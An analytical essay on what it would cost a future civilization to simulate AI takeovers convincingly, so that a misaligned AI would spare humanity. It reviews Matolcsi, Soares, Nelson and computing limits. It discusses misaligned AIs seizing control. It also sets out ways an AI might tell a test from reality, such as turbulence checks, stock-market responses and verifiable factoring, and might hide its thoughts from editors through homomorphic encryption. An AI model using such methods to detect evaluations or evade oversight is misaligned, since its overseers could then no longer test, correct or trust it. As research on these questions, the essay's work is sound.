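# What it would cost to simulate AI takeovers convincingly

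## The proposal and the items on its bill

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its builders meant to give it. If such an AI became capable enough to seize lasting control of the world, humanity might not survive. Much of the work on AI safety aims to prevent such a takeover, but since 2007 a few writers have proposed a remedy in case one happens anyway. Some other civilization that had managed to build a safe AI would run many simulations of societies that had not, let the AI in each of them take over, and reward the AIs that left the people alive. An AI that had just taken over the real world could not be sure it was not in one of these simulations, so it might spare humanity in the hope of the reward.

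Whether this could work depends partly on how many resources the simulations would take. They have to convince an AI that has just outwitted all of humanity, and the civilization may need to run very many of them.

### How the scheme works

The fullest version appeared on the forum LessWrong, in Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). It supposes that humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than any person and shares its makers' aims. Humanity and the AI spread through the universe until they meet advanced aliens or reach the limit that cosmic expansion sets on travel, and they devote a small fraction of their acquired resources to simulations. "The simulator" here means this civilization together with its AI.

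Each simulation contains a society that is about to build an AI powerful enough to take over the world. The society builds the AI, gives it the wrong goals and loses control of it. One such course of events is a takeover history. The simulator only has to deceive a young AI, meaning one that is just able to take over the world and has not yet had time to build far more capable successors or giant computers. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) uses "young AI" in nearly the same way, for an AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough for this. If they were not, he would use real planets, where life would evolve and build AI under an artificial sky with false stars while tiny robots monitored them.

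Once the AI has taken over, the simulator observes its behaviour. Matolcsi wants the AI to make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, and otherwise to leave people unharmed. It should then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only where humanity would otherwise wipe itself out. It must do this before it makes itself much more intelligent or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI breaks these rules if it first builds a cleverer successor to investigate that question, or if it starts colonizing space on a large scale, which would force the simulator to compute a much bigger world.

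If the AI complies, the simulator's own AI checks that the AI and its successors will keep the commitment. The simulator then reveals itself and gives the AI a reward in the simulator's universe (ten planets, in Matolcsi's illustration), which the AI may use as it likes so long as it does not torture anyone. If the AI harms the people or starts running tests, the simulator stops it and gives it at most a server to run on. Matolcsi wants every AI in the scheme to end up better off for having existed, so he does not intend the server as a punishment. His reasons are partly moral, and partly that a sophisticated AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

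### Why a real AI might comply

Base reality is the physical world, which nobody is simulating. An AI that takes over there will never meet a simulator or collect a reward. But if it cannot tell whether it is in base reality or a simulation, it has to weigh both possibilities.

Matolcsi uses the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the usual stand-in for an AI with some arbitrary goal. If this AI leaves Earth alone, it loses one planet's worth of paperclips if its world is real, but gains ten planets' worth if its world is one of the simulator's. Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in the simulation. Sparing humanity is the better bet when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. At even odds, the AI expects to gain five planets and lose half of one. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival has even more reason to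 comply, since one extra planet matters little to it and it would lose everything if shut down. Matolcsi allows that an AI that spares humanity may give up more than the one planet assumed here, because keeping Earth habitable may slow the start of its expansion into space.

Matolcsi argues for a high p mostly by counting. If the civilizations that succeed each run many takeover histories, more young AIs will be inside simulations than outside. The AI can also ask who would want to simulate a society at exactly this moment, and the descendants of such a society are an obvious candidate. Matolcsi says he published the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people would go through with the plan. Wei Dai objects in a comment on the post that nobody alive today can bind their successors to the plan, so neither we nor the AI can know that anyone will carry it out. That is true, but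 it lowers p without bringing it to zero. If an AI gave the plan only a one-in-five chance of ever going ahead, and thought itself almost certainly simulated if it did, it should still spare humanity by the calculation above.

The deal depends on the AI rewriting its code to bind itself while it is still unsure whether its world is real. In base reality, nobody interrupts it after that, and it goes on to take over the rest of the universe. The further it gets, the surer it becomes that its world is real, since a simulator would be unlikely to build one so large. Matolcsi lists several gaps in the deal. An AI in a hurry might kill many people during the takeover, before this reasoning restrains it. Another might not take the idea of being simulated seriously.

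### Where the idea came from

The earliest statement of the idea that Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson to SL4, an early internet forum on advanced AI. As Turchin recounts it, Nelson promised that if a friendly AI came into being, it would copy the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, test the copy in a simulation, and turn it off if it destroyed humanity. Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". Nate Soares rejected such schemes in "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" (2022), arguing among other things that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi wrote his post in September 2024 largely as a reply to Soares. He doesn't claim that its parts are new, but he replaces Nelson's threat with a reward.

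### The bill

Matolcsi's title promises a trick, and he says himself that there isn't one. He regards the scheme as essentially an acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. People in worlds where AI went well give up planets they could have used, so that people in worlds where it went badly can live. Their bill comes to this:

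total cost = number of histories × (run cost + average reward cost)

The run cost is the computing and matter that the simulator uses to produce one takeover history. The natural unit of computing is the operation, one elementary step. The number of operations depends on the history's fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation matches what its inhabitants would observe in base reality. A very high-fidelity simulation that follows every atom of a planet needs an enormous number of operations, far more than one that fills in a distant mountain only when somebody looks at it.

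The run cost also includes the simulated societies that will not lose control of their AI. If only one society in five ended in a takeover, each takeover history would cost as much as five runs, unless the simulator could choose starting conditions that made a takeover more likely.

The other item is upkeep. Matolcsi holds that anyone who creates beings in a simulation must do everything possible to ensure they end up glad to have been created. He would prefer the simulated people to have no inner experience, or to be played by willing actors from outside. If the AI would notice such substitutes, the simulator owes the simulated people some kind of afterlife, good enough to make up for whatever they went through. The AI itself can't be replaced in this way. If simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI in base reality could work out that it was not in a simulation, and the scheme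 would not influence it. So the simulator may have to look after an AI that can be better or worse off, and the server promised to uncooperative AIs is part of that upkeep.

The reward cost is whatever the simulator gives out beyond that minimum. The formula takes an average because not every AI earns the reward. If three in ten complied and received ten planets each, the average would be three planets, and the rewards for a million histories would total three million planets. Oddly, this makes the total cost highest when the scheme works best. If young AIs ignore the offer, the simulator spends almost nothing beyond the cost of the runs, but real AIs are presumably ignoring it too.

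Matolcsi would also reward a highly capable AI that deliberately chose not to scheme and let its makers train it into alignment, so that a takeover is not the only way to earn a reward. The simulator would keep a copy of the AI from before the training changed its values, revive that copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as much as an AI that seized power and then handed that power to an aligned successor.

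Martin Randall, commenting on Matolcsi's post, divides the expense in much the same way. His "Base Cost" is the cost of simulating a universe plus the cost of treating everyone in it ethically afterwards. His "Bribe Cost" is the cost of rewarding participants above that ethical minimum. Randall adds that simulators would probably not render creatures such as fish in enough detail to make them conscious, since fish cannot respond to incentives and conscious fish would only add to the Base Cost. Using less detail can therefore reduce both the cost of running the simulation and the cost of ethical treatment afterwards.

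Operations and planets have to be converted to a common unit before they can be added. The simulator can make a planet's worth of matter into a computer, so it can express the operations in a run as a number of planets computing for a number of hours. A run uses up energy but leaves the simulator with a computer it can use for another history, whereas the simulator never gets back a planet it gives to an AI.

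### Which quantities are in dispute

Hardly anyone disputes the form of the calculation, but people disagree about what to put into it. The number of histories multiplies everything else, so a large error in one estimate can outweigh careful work on another.

The resources needed to run the simulations are the least settled item. They depend on whether a simulator needs more computing power than the mind it simulates, and on how much of the surrounding world it can leave out. Matolcsi thinks they would probably be small compared with the rewards.

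The formula has no separate term for fidelity, but fidelity drives the run cost. It also determines which histories count, because a simulation that the AI sees through gives a real AI no reason to doubt that its world is real. Matolcsi thinks it very unlikely that the AI would see through the simulation, especially since the simulator can interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking. In a reply to him, the commenter habryka says he thinks that fooling even a newly created superintelligence is generally very hard.

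Matolcsi doesn't specify how many histories to simulate. He says the simulator should run enough of them for the AI to think itself more likely simulated than not, which means running more if civilizations like ours seldom succeed in aligning their AI. Soares, commenting under the post, denies that the number matters. In his view, an AI that cares about the world beyond its own senses will consider how much it stands to gain or lose across all the worlds it might affect, which doesn't depend on how many copies of it somebody has run.

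The size of the reward is also undecided. Matolcsi calls his ten planets a made-up number and would base the real figure on what the AI gives up by showing mercy. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, agrees with most of the post but thinks a few planets would be far too little.

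## The case that convincing simulations are cheap

Matolcsi thinks the simulations would take few resources to run, mainly because they only have to convince a young AI. Soares had argued that people with today's technology could not make such an AI believe they were simulating it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi agrees, but he doesn't think we can infer anything from this about what our descendants could do with the resources of many galaxies.

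The young AI also has no other world to compare its own with. It might calculate that simulating its surroundings would take more computing power than its universe could supply. But the simulator's universe might be larger, or might have different physics that allow other kinds of computing, so the calculation can't prove that the AI's surroundings are real.

A simulation can also serve its purpose if the AI inside strongly suspects that it is simulated, since Matolcsi wants the AI to take that possibility seriously. The simulator must avoid any flaw that appears in every simulation and never in base reality, because a real AI could look for the flaw, fail to find it and conclude that its world is real. Flaws that appear in only some simulations would do less harm. Suppose the simulator runs 1,000 histories for every real takeover, and the AI finds a giveaway in nine out of ten of them. A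 real AI that finds nothing would still have 100 simulated counterparts that also found nothing, so by simple counting it should think itself 100 times more likely to be simulated than real.

### Ending the run early

The early-commitment rule, which requires the AI to bind itself before it grows much smarter or starts testing its world, reduces the compute needed for each run because the simulator can stop as soon as the AI complies or breaks the rule. The simulator never has to compute the billion years of human life that a compliant AI has promised to allow, or what a noncompliant AI's successors or starships would do. Matolcsi also forbids computations and experiments that the AI expects would take a great deal of compute to simulate, though he doubts that it could do anything that demanding without leaving its planet.

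In a comment under his blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson passes on a worry from a correspondent, gwern0, that the AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to find out whether its universe has a limit. Nelson thought this could defeat the scheme if the simulator could neither deter the AI from trying nor fake the result. He had already sketched a deterrent in October 2007, in a draft on the same blog page as *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). If the AI did something whose effects on its surroundings the simulator could not compute, the simulator would cut off all the AI's reward. This would give the AI a reason to avoid such actions.

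Deterrence works only on an AI that has guessed the rule. A real AI will never hear from a simulator, so it has to work out what a simulator would want. To help, Matolcsi addresses parts of his post to a future AI and reminds it that testing is against the rules.

One commenter under the post points out that an AI might prefer to wait. It could leave people alive for now, grow until it could run powerful simulations of its own, and kill everyone later if the deal turned out to be worthless. The early-commitment rule discourages waiting, because a simulated AI that waited would get a server instead of ten planets.

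### Ways to simulate less

If deterrence fails, the simulator can still fake the result by interfering with the AI's sensors and thoughts, as Matolcsi suggests. Instead of computing the true outcome of a difficult experiment, it could supply a plausible reading and remove any suspicion the AI had. Nelson left open whether the simulator could go even further and "just build a cardboard box" with the right inputs and outputs (October draft, on the page with *Adam Elga on deterrence*).

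Tampering with thoughts works only if the simulator can change one belief without disturbing the decision it wants to observe. If the edited AI no longer decides as a real one would, rewarding it gives a real AI no reason to cooperate. Matolcsi isn't sure such tampering is morally permissible. Soares thinks intercepting a great many of the AI's internal checks would strain the bargain and come close to a threat. An AI that suspects somebody has altered its reasoning also has less reason to trust any of its conclusions, including the conclusion that it should spare humanity.

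Matolcsi prefers actors or people without conscious experience for moral reasons, but using them would also save the simulator the resources needed to provide an afterlife. He assumes the AI could not tell the difference, since it cannot check whether a person is conscious.

How much computing this saves depends on the substitute. A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person but lacks experience, so simulating one in full would take as much computing as simulating a person. Many philosophers deny that zombies are possible. A program that only imitated people's outward behaviour could need far less computing, but an AI that had taken over the planet could examine their brains and might detect the imitation. Actors would behave convincingly, but to fill the roles of Earth's roughly eight billion people, either billions of volunteers would have to spend years acting or each would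 have to play a great many parts.

Matolcsi's other two suggestions would mostly change what the AI believes about its simulators. If only one civilization in a thousand aligned its AI, that civilization would have to run about a thousand histories to match the number of real takeovers. A young AI that judged the people around it hopeless at alignment might conclude that successful civilizations were too rare to matter. Matolcsi therefore suggests simulating some societies that are less coordinated and less prepared than ours. An AI in a hopeless society would then have to consider that a more competent civilization might be simulating it. Such societies would presumably also lose control of their AI more often, so the simulator would waste fewer runs.

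He would also simulate worlds with an Earth like ours in a much smaller universe. An AI there should suspect that the universe outside is vastly bigger, and that whoever is simulating it could reward it well with a tiny share of their resources. The simulator might also have less sky to compute.

Both suggestions work only indirectly. A real AI in our world sees a universe of our size and a society as competent as ours, so it can't be in one of the smaller universes or less competent societies. It has a reason to comply only if it thinks somebody in a larger universe, or from a more competent civilization, is simulating worlds like ours. Matolcsi eventually describes this in the comments as an insurance contract between civilizations that do not yet know how big their universe is or how well they will do. But if one universe were the biggest and its inhabitants knew it, they would gain nothing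 by taking part and could only do so out of charity.

### Real planets under a false sky

Matolcsi's fallback is to use real planets on which life evolves under an artificial sky, which removes most doubts about fidelity. The atoms, cells and computers on the planet are real, so laboratory experiments give the right results without anyone computing them. Simulated minds might count for less than physical ones when an AI estimates where it is likely to be, but Matolcsi finds it hard to see why an AI on such a planet would count for less than one on Earth.

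Only the sky is fake, but faking it is harder than it sounds. Our civilization put people on the Moon and sent probes past Neptune long before it could build an AI able to take over. The simulator would therefore have to put the false stars beyond the outermost planet or invent the data the probes sent back.

Each history would take at least one planet and, if Earth is typical, about 4.5 billion years. A star like the Sun shines steadily for roughly ten billion years, so one planet could produce at most two histories. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that cosmic expansion carries three galaxies out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe (the galaxies that a civilization leaving Earth now could ever get to). That implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion usable planets, about 1.5 × 10^21 planets would be available for these histories.

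Matolcsi mentions that the scheme might take a billionth of our resources, which would be 1.5 trillion planets. If each history used up one planet and every AI earned ten more, the simulator could run about 140 billion histories.

But that assumes every planet produces an AI takeover, and nobody knows how often life evolves into something that can build an AI. If one planet in a million did, each history would require simulating a million planets, and the same resources would produce about 1.5 million histories. At one in a trillion, they would produce one or two. The simulator could save time by starting with a planet that already has people, cities and fossils, but an AI could then look for mistakes in the invented past, and the doubts about fidelity would return.

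The upkeep could also be enormous. About 100 billion people have been born on Earth, along with far more animals, and the simulator can't replace them with actors on a planet where life really evolves. Matolcsi concedes that people would first need to figure out how to rerun evolution ethically.

Soares suggests a source of physical planets that would take fewer resources. The simulators could watch for aliens that evolved on their own and wait until those aliens were about to launch a misaligned AI. The simulators would not have to create anyone, but such aliens may not exist, and hiding a civilization that spans galaxies may take a lot of resources.

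If using a real planet works as a fallback, it also sets a rough ceiling on how much computation a simulation could sensibly use. Nick Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform about 10^42 operations a second, which comes to about 10^59 operations over 4.5 billion years. Even if every real planet produced a takeover, using one would take fewer resources than simulating its history only if the simulation needed more than 10^59 operations.

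### The run cost beside the reward

Matolcsi writes in a comment that running the simulations is "likely cheap compared to the payment". He gives no figures, but ten planets could do a great deal of computing. Suppose a planet-sized computer lasts ten billion years. A simulated history that ran on it for one billion years would use a tenth of a planet, or a hundredth of the ten-planet reward for an AI that complied. The comparison depends on how many AIs comply, however. If only one in a thousand did, the average reward would be a hundredth of a planet, and the same simulation would use ten times that much.

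One commenter who rejects the scheme agrees that the simulations would be cheap, calling them "very short term and low fidelity things", but thinks this counts against the plan. An AI that had conquered its universe could also run cheap simulations, in which ruthless young AIs got to pursue their goals undisturbed. If it ran enough of them, a real young AI would again expect to gain from being ruthless. Matolcsi replies that the conquering AI's main expense would be the payments, since it would have to outbid humans, some of whom would give far more than one planet to save Earth. Neither estimates the cost of a run, so their agreement that it would be cheap is only weak evidence.

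Greenblatt suggests that the simulator may not need to deceive anyone. Some AIs might treat the scheme as a trade and comply whenever they expected the other side to predict their choice correctly. For those AIs, an accurate prediction would work as well as a simulation. Matolcsi doesn't want to count on the first AI that takes over to reason this way. He also suspects that predicting a complex AI accurately may require something much like a simulation, so the simulator would save little by predicting instead.

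### How long the AI stays young

Matolcsi offers little evidence that a young AI could not tell whether it was in a simulation. He finds it hard to imagine how one could become confident that its world was real, but he does not go through the checks it might try. Soares thinks it would be hard to fool a superintelligence this way, and in *Distinguishing test from training* he asks readers to consider how they would recognize the real world after a series of simulations. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists, among the ways the scheme could fail, a simulation that needs a "prohibitively large number of resources".

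The early-commitment rule saves money only if the AI can bind itself while it is still too limited to see through the simulation. Matolcsi admits in a footnote that this may not be easy. To change its own goals reliably and permanently, the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem, and he would let it take as long as it needed. But if that took decades, the simulator would have to run the world for decades, and by then the AI might know much more than it did when it took over. Matolcsi seems to think the AI could become much more capable before it could see through the simulation, since the successors he worries about have brains the size of Jupiter. He doesn't show that an AI would learn to bind itself before it learned to recognize a simulation.

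An AI that can outwit all of humanity is probably also good at AI research. It may have improved itself or seized most of the world's computers during the takeover, before it considered sparing anyone. Nelson avoided this problem in his 2007 draft by assuming an AI with a fixed limit on its computing.

The simulator also can't stop an AI from noticing things by accident. An AI that has taken over a planet will probably run its laboratories, telescopes and chip factories for ordinary reasons, and any of them might reveal an inconsistency. The simulator can't treat this ordinary work as a forbidden test, so it would have to get all those details right or keep altering the AI's thoughts.

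## The case that a superintelligence could not be fooled at an affordable price

*Distinguishing test from training*, which Soares published in November 2022, almost two years before Matolcsi's post, argues against a different plan. Some people hoped to control a powerful AI by keeping it unsure whether its training had ended. Developers correct an AI that misbehaves during training, so an AI that might still be in training has a reason to behave, and if it stayed unsure, it might go on behaving in the real world. Soares finds the plan extremely unpromising. The AI might not care about the corrections, and even if it did, he doubts that its makers could keep it unsure about something that is obvious to them.

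He has in mind simulations made by present-day developers, or people not much more advanced. They are less intelligent than the AI they want to deceive, and they have only today's computers to build false worlds with. Much of his argument depends on this, but some of it would apply to any simulator.

### Three signs of the real world

The first sign of a simulation is its size. An AI in a small simulated environment, such as a video game, will find nothing there that could have produced it: no chip factories, no researchers, and no evolutionary history that could have led to researchers. Base reality is the first place large enough to contain a plausible explanation of the AI and its makers, and the first with far more computing power than the AI itself. Soares thinks the AI could verify this with experiments, for example in fluid dynamics. A simulator has to calculate how turbulent water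 flows or get it wrong, while in base reality the water flows without anyone computing it.

Soares's second sign is how complex systems respond to superintelligent action. Suppose the AI makes some brilliant trades on a stock market, and traders of human intelligence make a billion trades in response over the next 24 hours. Developers could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but they could not record a billion intelligent ones in advance, because the right responses depend on the AI's trades, which no human would have thought of.

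The third sign is the simplicity of physical law. Soares suspects that the video game Minecraft's source code is more complicated than the laws of physics, because it is full of arbitrary choices. An AI in Minecraft could infer that such a world exists mostly because somebody made it. Our own laws may be so simple that "physics is reality" is a simpler hypothesis than "somebody is simulating this elsewhere". Soares assumes that somebody, somewhere, is simulating a universe like ours. He therefore thinks the AI should ask to what degree its world is a simulation, and he expects the answer to be low. He acknowledges that this may all be confused metaphysics.

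### How a faked result spreads

Soares doesn't claim that deceiving a superintelligence is impossible. Developers could intercept each check and insert a false memory of its result, so that the AI remembered finding enormous computing power in a tiny world. But they would then have to protect the false memory from everything the AI did with it.

Suppose the AI tries to find the prime factors of a very large number. This can take an enormous amount of computing, but checking the answer takes almost none, since the AI only has to multiply the factors together. If the developers supply false factors, they must also falsify the multiplication. Soares imagines the AI then building the factors into its other thoughts and actions, so that these work only if the factors are right. It might, for instance, use the factors to lock files that it will need later. The developers would then have to fake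 the unlocking, the contents of the files, and whatever the AI did with those contents. They could instead detach the AI's later thoughts from the factors and fake its checks that the two were still connected, but they would have to understand its mind very thoroughly to do so.

Soares admits that this would normally be a paranoid way for an AI to behave. But the plan requires the AI to know that its makers alter its thoughts, since otherwise it would have no reason to wonder in the real world whether somebody was still altering them. An AI that knows this has good reason to protect itself. It might even learn to think in homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it, which would prevent its makers from reading the thoughts they needed to edit.

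The AI's makers would also have to keep editing for as long as it kept learning. It would combine old facts in new ways, and any combination might turn a fact they had thought harmless into a clue. An AI in Minecraft might start to wonder why the signs are in English. Its makers would have to notice the thought and supply a convincing story about a larger world that English came from. Soares expects the AI to resist them, because computing power is useful for almost any goal and so it will want to know how much there is. If they miss one such thought, he expects the AI to destroy Earth when they release it.

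He concludes that the plan is "alignment-complete", meaning that anyone who could carry it out could also solve the alignment problem. People who understood a mind well enough to fake every check, however capable it became, could use that understanding to build an AI they didn't need to deceive.

### When the simulator is the more capable party

This conclusion does not apply to Matolcsi's simulators, because they already have an aligned superintelligence. They deceive simulated AIs to influence AIs in other worlds, and building another aligned AI at home would not help the people there. A comment quoted in *The Reverse Basilisk* has the same problem. It argues that only builders who could barely create a superintelligence would want to test one with false sensory data, that such builders could not keep the data consistent, and that the superintelligence would know this. The argument would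 be good if checking one's own AI were the only reason to stage a false world. Nelson's old proposal, which also comes up in the discussion, gives a mature civilization another reason.

A mature simulator can also recover from mistakes. Soares's developers lose the Earth if they miss one revealing thought, whereas a simulator that misses one loses a single takeover history and can start another. The loss is serious only if the same flaw turns up in every run. The advantage in ability also shifts from the AI to the simulator, which may have had millions of years to prepare for a young AI. Even encrypting its thoughts should protect the AI less, because a simulator that records the whole computation also records the AI creating its key.

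The size of a world also loses most of its value as evidence that the world is real. The society in a simulated takeover history would train its AI in small environments before releasing it, just as ours would. The simulated AI would therefore move from small worlds into a large one, where it would find chip factories, researchers and fossils. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI could recognize reality as the first place where people give it narrow jobs unlike its broad training, but the simulated society would presumably give its AI such jobs too.

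Another commenter calls size a bad objection and estimates the resources needed to simulate a large world. The example is a region 100 million light-years across, simulated for 100 million years, with each unit of simulated space and time using ten units of real space and time. This would take roughly one part in 10^15 of the observable universe over the next 10^15 years. The reachable universe has only about a twentieth of that volume, but the share would still be tiny. However, the tenfold overhead is a guess, and the estimate covers only one history. At that rate, about 40 trillion histories would use up all of the reachable universe's resources over that period.

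An AI might still think a large world too expensive to be a simulation. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes how an AI could compare the cost of staging a situation with what an evaluator would pay. Suppose someone tells an AI that they control a country's nuclear arsenal, and asks whether they should use it to make the AI ruler of the world. Asking takes about a minute of a person's time, so the AI should suspect a test. By the same reasoning, a planet with eight billion intelligent inhabitants is far too expensive for any evaluator on Earth today to stage as a test. But the comparison requires some idea of the evaluator's budget, and Matolcsi replies that a young AI cannot know what computing or physics exists outside its world. He adds in a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the AI should also doubt its own perceptions.

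An AI that doesn't know what lies outside its world can't rule out that it is in a simulation. But to consider this likely, it would need evidence that civilizations run these simulations in large numbers.

### Where Soares's objections still raise the cost

The stock market example shows a limit on how much computation a mature simulator can save. If the simulated people think as well as real ones, their trades will be intelligent responses to whatever the AI does, and the simulator won't have to fake them. If it replaces them with imitations that need less computation, it faces the problem Soares described, because the imitations must respond sensibly to moves nobody has made before. A young AI will have plenty of responses to examine, because it has just outwitted governments, companies and armies and presumably kept a record of how they reacted.

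The argument that lies spread applies only to false results. If the simulator actually factors the AI's number, it can return the correct factors, and it doesn't matter how widely the AI uses them. The cost depends on how much computing the AI can demand. For each difficult check, the simulator can either compute the true answer or give a false one and then do an unknown amount of editing. Editing is more attractive under Matolcsi's scheme than under the plan Soares attacked, because the deception has to last only until the AI binds itself, and a compliant AI would not be trying to expose it.

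Editing a mind would still take detailed knowledge of it. Different takeover histories may produce AIs with very different designs, and the simulator would have to understand each one. An aligned superintelligence may be able to do this, but it would add to the run cost of every history that relied on editing. Neither Soares nor Matolcsi estimates how much.

### Whether simple laws count against a simulation

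Soares's third sign does not depend on how capable the simulator is. An AI in a perfect simulation would observe the same simple laws as one in base reality, so it could not use them to tell which it was in. The dispute is over how probable the AI should consider each possibility before it observes those laws.

Commenting under Matolcsi's post, dxu addresses this question with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that favours explanations that can be written as shorter computer programs. A program that places the AI in base reality has to compute the physical universe and locate the AI in it. A program that places the AI in a simulation has to compute the same universe, find a civilization running simulations, and locate the AI inside one of them. The second program looks longer, so the AI should consider it less likely that it is in a simulation. Soares endorses the argument.

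Matolcsi replies that the two descriptions seem equally long. One specifies the Earth and then the AI's time and place on it. The other specifies a planet with a server and then the AI's time and place on the simulated Earth. This comparison seems to omit a rule that the second description must also contain, for reading a world out of the states of a computer. No such rule is needed if the simulator uses a real planet under a false sky, and Matolcsi uses that case to show that simplicity can't favour our planet over another one. Soares also answers that the simulator has a vast number of possible histories to choose from. The strength of that answer depends on how closely the simulator's guesses match the real takeovers.

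A penalty for complexity would force the simulator to offer the AI more, but it wouldn't necessarily ruin the scheme. Suppose counting alone gave the AI even odds of being in a simulation, and the penalty made that hypothesis a thousand times less likely relative to base reality. Ten planets would no longer be enough, and the simulator would have to offer more than a thousand for each planet the AI gave up. Soares thinks the degree to which our world is a simulation is probably quite small, and Matolcsi guesses that it is quite high, but neither gives a number.

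### Tampering and the bargain

Soares took up the question again in the 2024 debate, this time considering mature simulators. He had by then conceded some points to Matolcsi, but he still thought it would be "actually pretty hard" to make a superintelligence believe it might be in base reality when it was not. Unless the simulator intercepted a huge number of the AI's internal checks, he thought this would be hard even for another superintelligence, partly because simulated takeovers would differ from real ones. He added that if the deception failed, simulators would have far less to bargain with.

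He worries that interception strains the trade and verges on a threat. Elsewhere in the debate, he treats an offer as a threat if the AI would be better off if it had never been made, and if nobody would bother making it to an AI known to refuse. He expects a sane AI to ignore such offers. Greater ability does not help the simulator here, because a real AI decides whether to cooperate partly by considering how simulators treat AIs like itself. habryka also warns in the debate that fooling young superintelligences would probably bring retaliation from adult ones.

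Matolcsi answers that he isn't trying to fool anyone, since he always offers the AI a deal that benefits it. That is true of most of his scheme, but he also suggests altering the thoughts of simulated AIs so that they underestimate humanity's chances of solving alignment. A real AI that calculated a very low chance then couldn't trust its answer. Matolcsi thinks the scheme could work without this. An AI might well refuse to trade with a party that tampers with its reasoning, even if it would accept a trade with one that hides its existence.

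A simulator that gave up tampering would have to ensure that every calculation and experiment the AI ran before committing itself gave the same result as in base reality. It would need enough computing power to produce those results, however much computation they required.

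## Whether a simulator must out-compute the mind it simulates

Whether a simulator needs a more powerful computer than the mind it simulates depends on whether "more powerful" means more total operations, more speed, or more memory. A simulator that really runs the AI needs slightly more operations than the AI itself uses, because it has to do all of the AI's thinking and also run a world around it. It does not need to be faster, and how much memory it needs depends on its method.

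### Total operations

One computer can imitate another by reading a description of it and carrying out its steps. A machine that can imitate any other is a universal machine, and the extra steps it takes are its overhead. Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, worked out the overhead for Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on long tapes. A machine with only one tape sometimes needs about n² steps to imitate n steps of a machine with several tapes, because it has to keep moving back and forth along its tape. Hennie and Stearns showed that a machine with two tapes needs only about n log n steps.

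Their machine keeps the symbols it will need next close at hand and stores the rest in areas that double in size with distance. Most steps disturb only the nearest areas. Reaching twice as far takes twice the work, but the machine does it only half as often. In simulating a computation of n steps, each distance adds roughly n steps to the total, and there are about log n distances. For a computation of 10^29 steps, log n (to base 2) is about 96, so the simulator would need roughly a hundred times as many operations as the AI.

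In practice, the simulator could probably run the AI with less overhead. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on how large a computer would have to be to simulate our universe, describes the emulator QEMU, which runs software written for one kind of processor on another. QEMU translates a block of instructions once and stores the translation for reuse, so some programs run at nearly full speed. If the simulator built the same chips that the AI uses and ran the AI's code on them, there would be almost no overhead.

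The overhead rises steeply if the simulator has to reproduce the hardware in detail. In the essay's example, an emulation of the 1972 arcade game *Pong* that simulates every transistor runs at ten frames a second at most on a three-gigahertz processor. A simulator would need that much detail only where the AI examined its own chips closely.

The simulator might also need fewer operations than the AI. If the AI repeats a calculation, or if AIs in several histories do the same one, the simulator can do it once and copy the result. It might also use a faster algorithm for something the AI does slowly. The essay's example of such savings is Hashlife, a program for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Hashlife stores the results for patterns it has already processed, so on repetitive grids it can run much faster than a program that updates every cell.

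No shortcut of this kind works on every program. If a predictor could always work out a program's answer in far fewer steps than the program takes, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and gives the opposite answer, so the predictor would be wrong about it. This idea underlies the time hierarchy theorem, which Hennie and Stearns sharpened with their simulation. The theorem shows that, for any reasonable time limit, some problems can be solved within the limit but no machine can solve them faster by more than about a logarithmic factor.

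The theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for simulating a particular AI, and the simulator only needs shortcuts for the minds it runs. But if the AI is already efficient, a shortcut would remove little computation. Unless the simulator can predict the AI's choice without running the AI, it will probably need at least roughly as many operations as the AI does.

### Speed

The simulator can run those operations at any speed. If it computes one second of the AI's life each year, the simulated clocks slow down along with the AI's thoughts, so the AI still measures an ordinary second. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, makes this point about a person who runs a simulation of their own universe. The person would see their simulated copy fall further and further behind, but no experiment would let the copy detect this.

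So a simulator could run an AI on a computer a million times slower than the AI's own. One simulated year would take a million years, which is short for a civilization with billions of years of starlight left. Matolcsi's fallback of real planets under a false sky cannot be slowed down this way, because an AI on a real planet thinks in real time and whatever produces the sky has to keep up with it.

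Part of the intuition that a simulator must be faster may come from the fact that no machine can run a perfect copy of itself faster than it runs. If a machine that must print either 0 or 1 at noon could run such a copy slightly faster, the copy would reach its simulated noon at, say, 11:59. The machine could then read the copy's answer and print the other digit, which would mean the copy was not perfect.

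Wolpert proves a version of this for a computer that simulates its entire universe, including the computer. Suppose that by noon the computer had finished calculating the state of the universe at noon. Its memory would have to hold a complete description of that same memory, plus a description of everything outside the computer, so it would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible. Wolpert also proves that the computer can complete the calculation if it is allowed to finish after noon.

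This limit matters little for simulating takeover histories. The simulated planet contains a young AI but not the simulator's computer, so no computer has to hold a description of itself. The limit would matter to a young AI that hoped to foresee its own decision by running a faster copy of itself and its surroundings.

### Memory

A simulator may not need to store as much as the whole universe it simulates, because it can compute parts of that universe only when somebody looks at them, or simulate only one planet or one mind. *Simulation Inferences* first argues that a universe made of n units of space and time needs a simulator made of at least n + 1, but gives up most of that argument for these reasons. It concludes only that the simulating universe must be somewhat larger than the smallest volume that physicists talk about.

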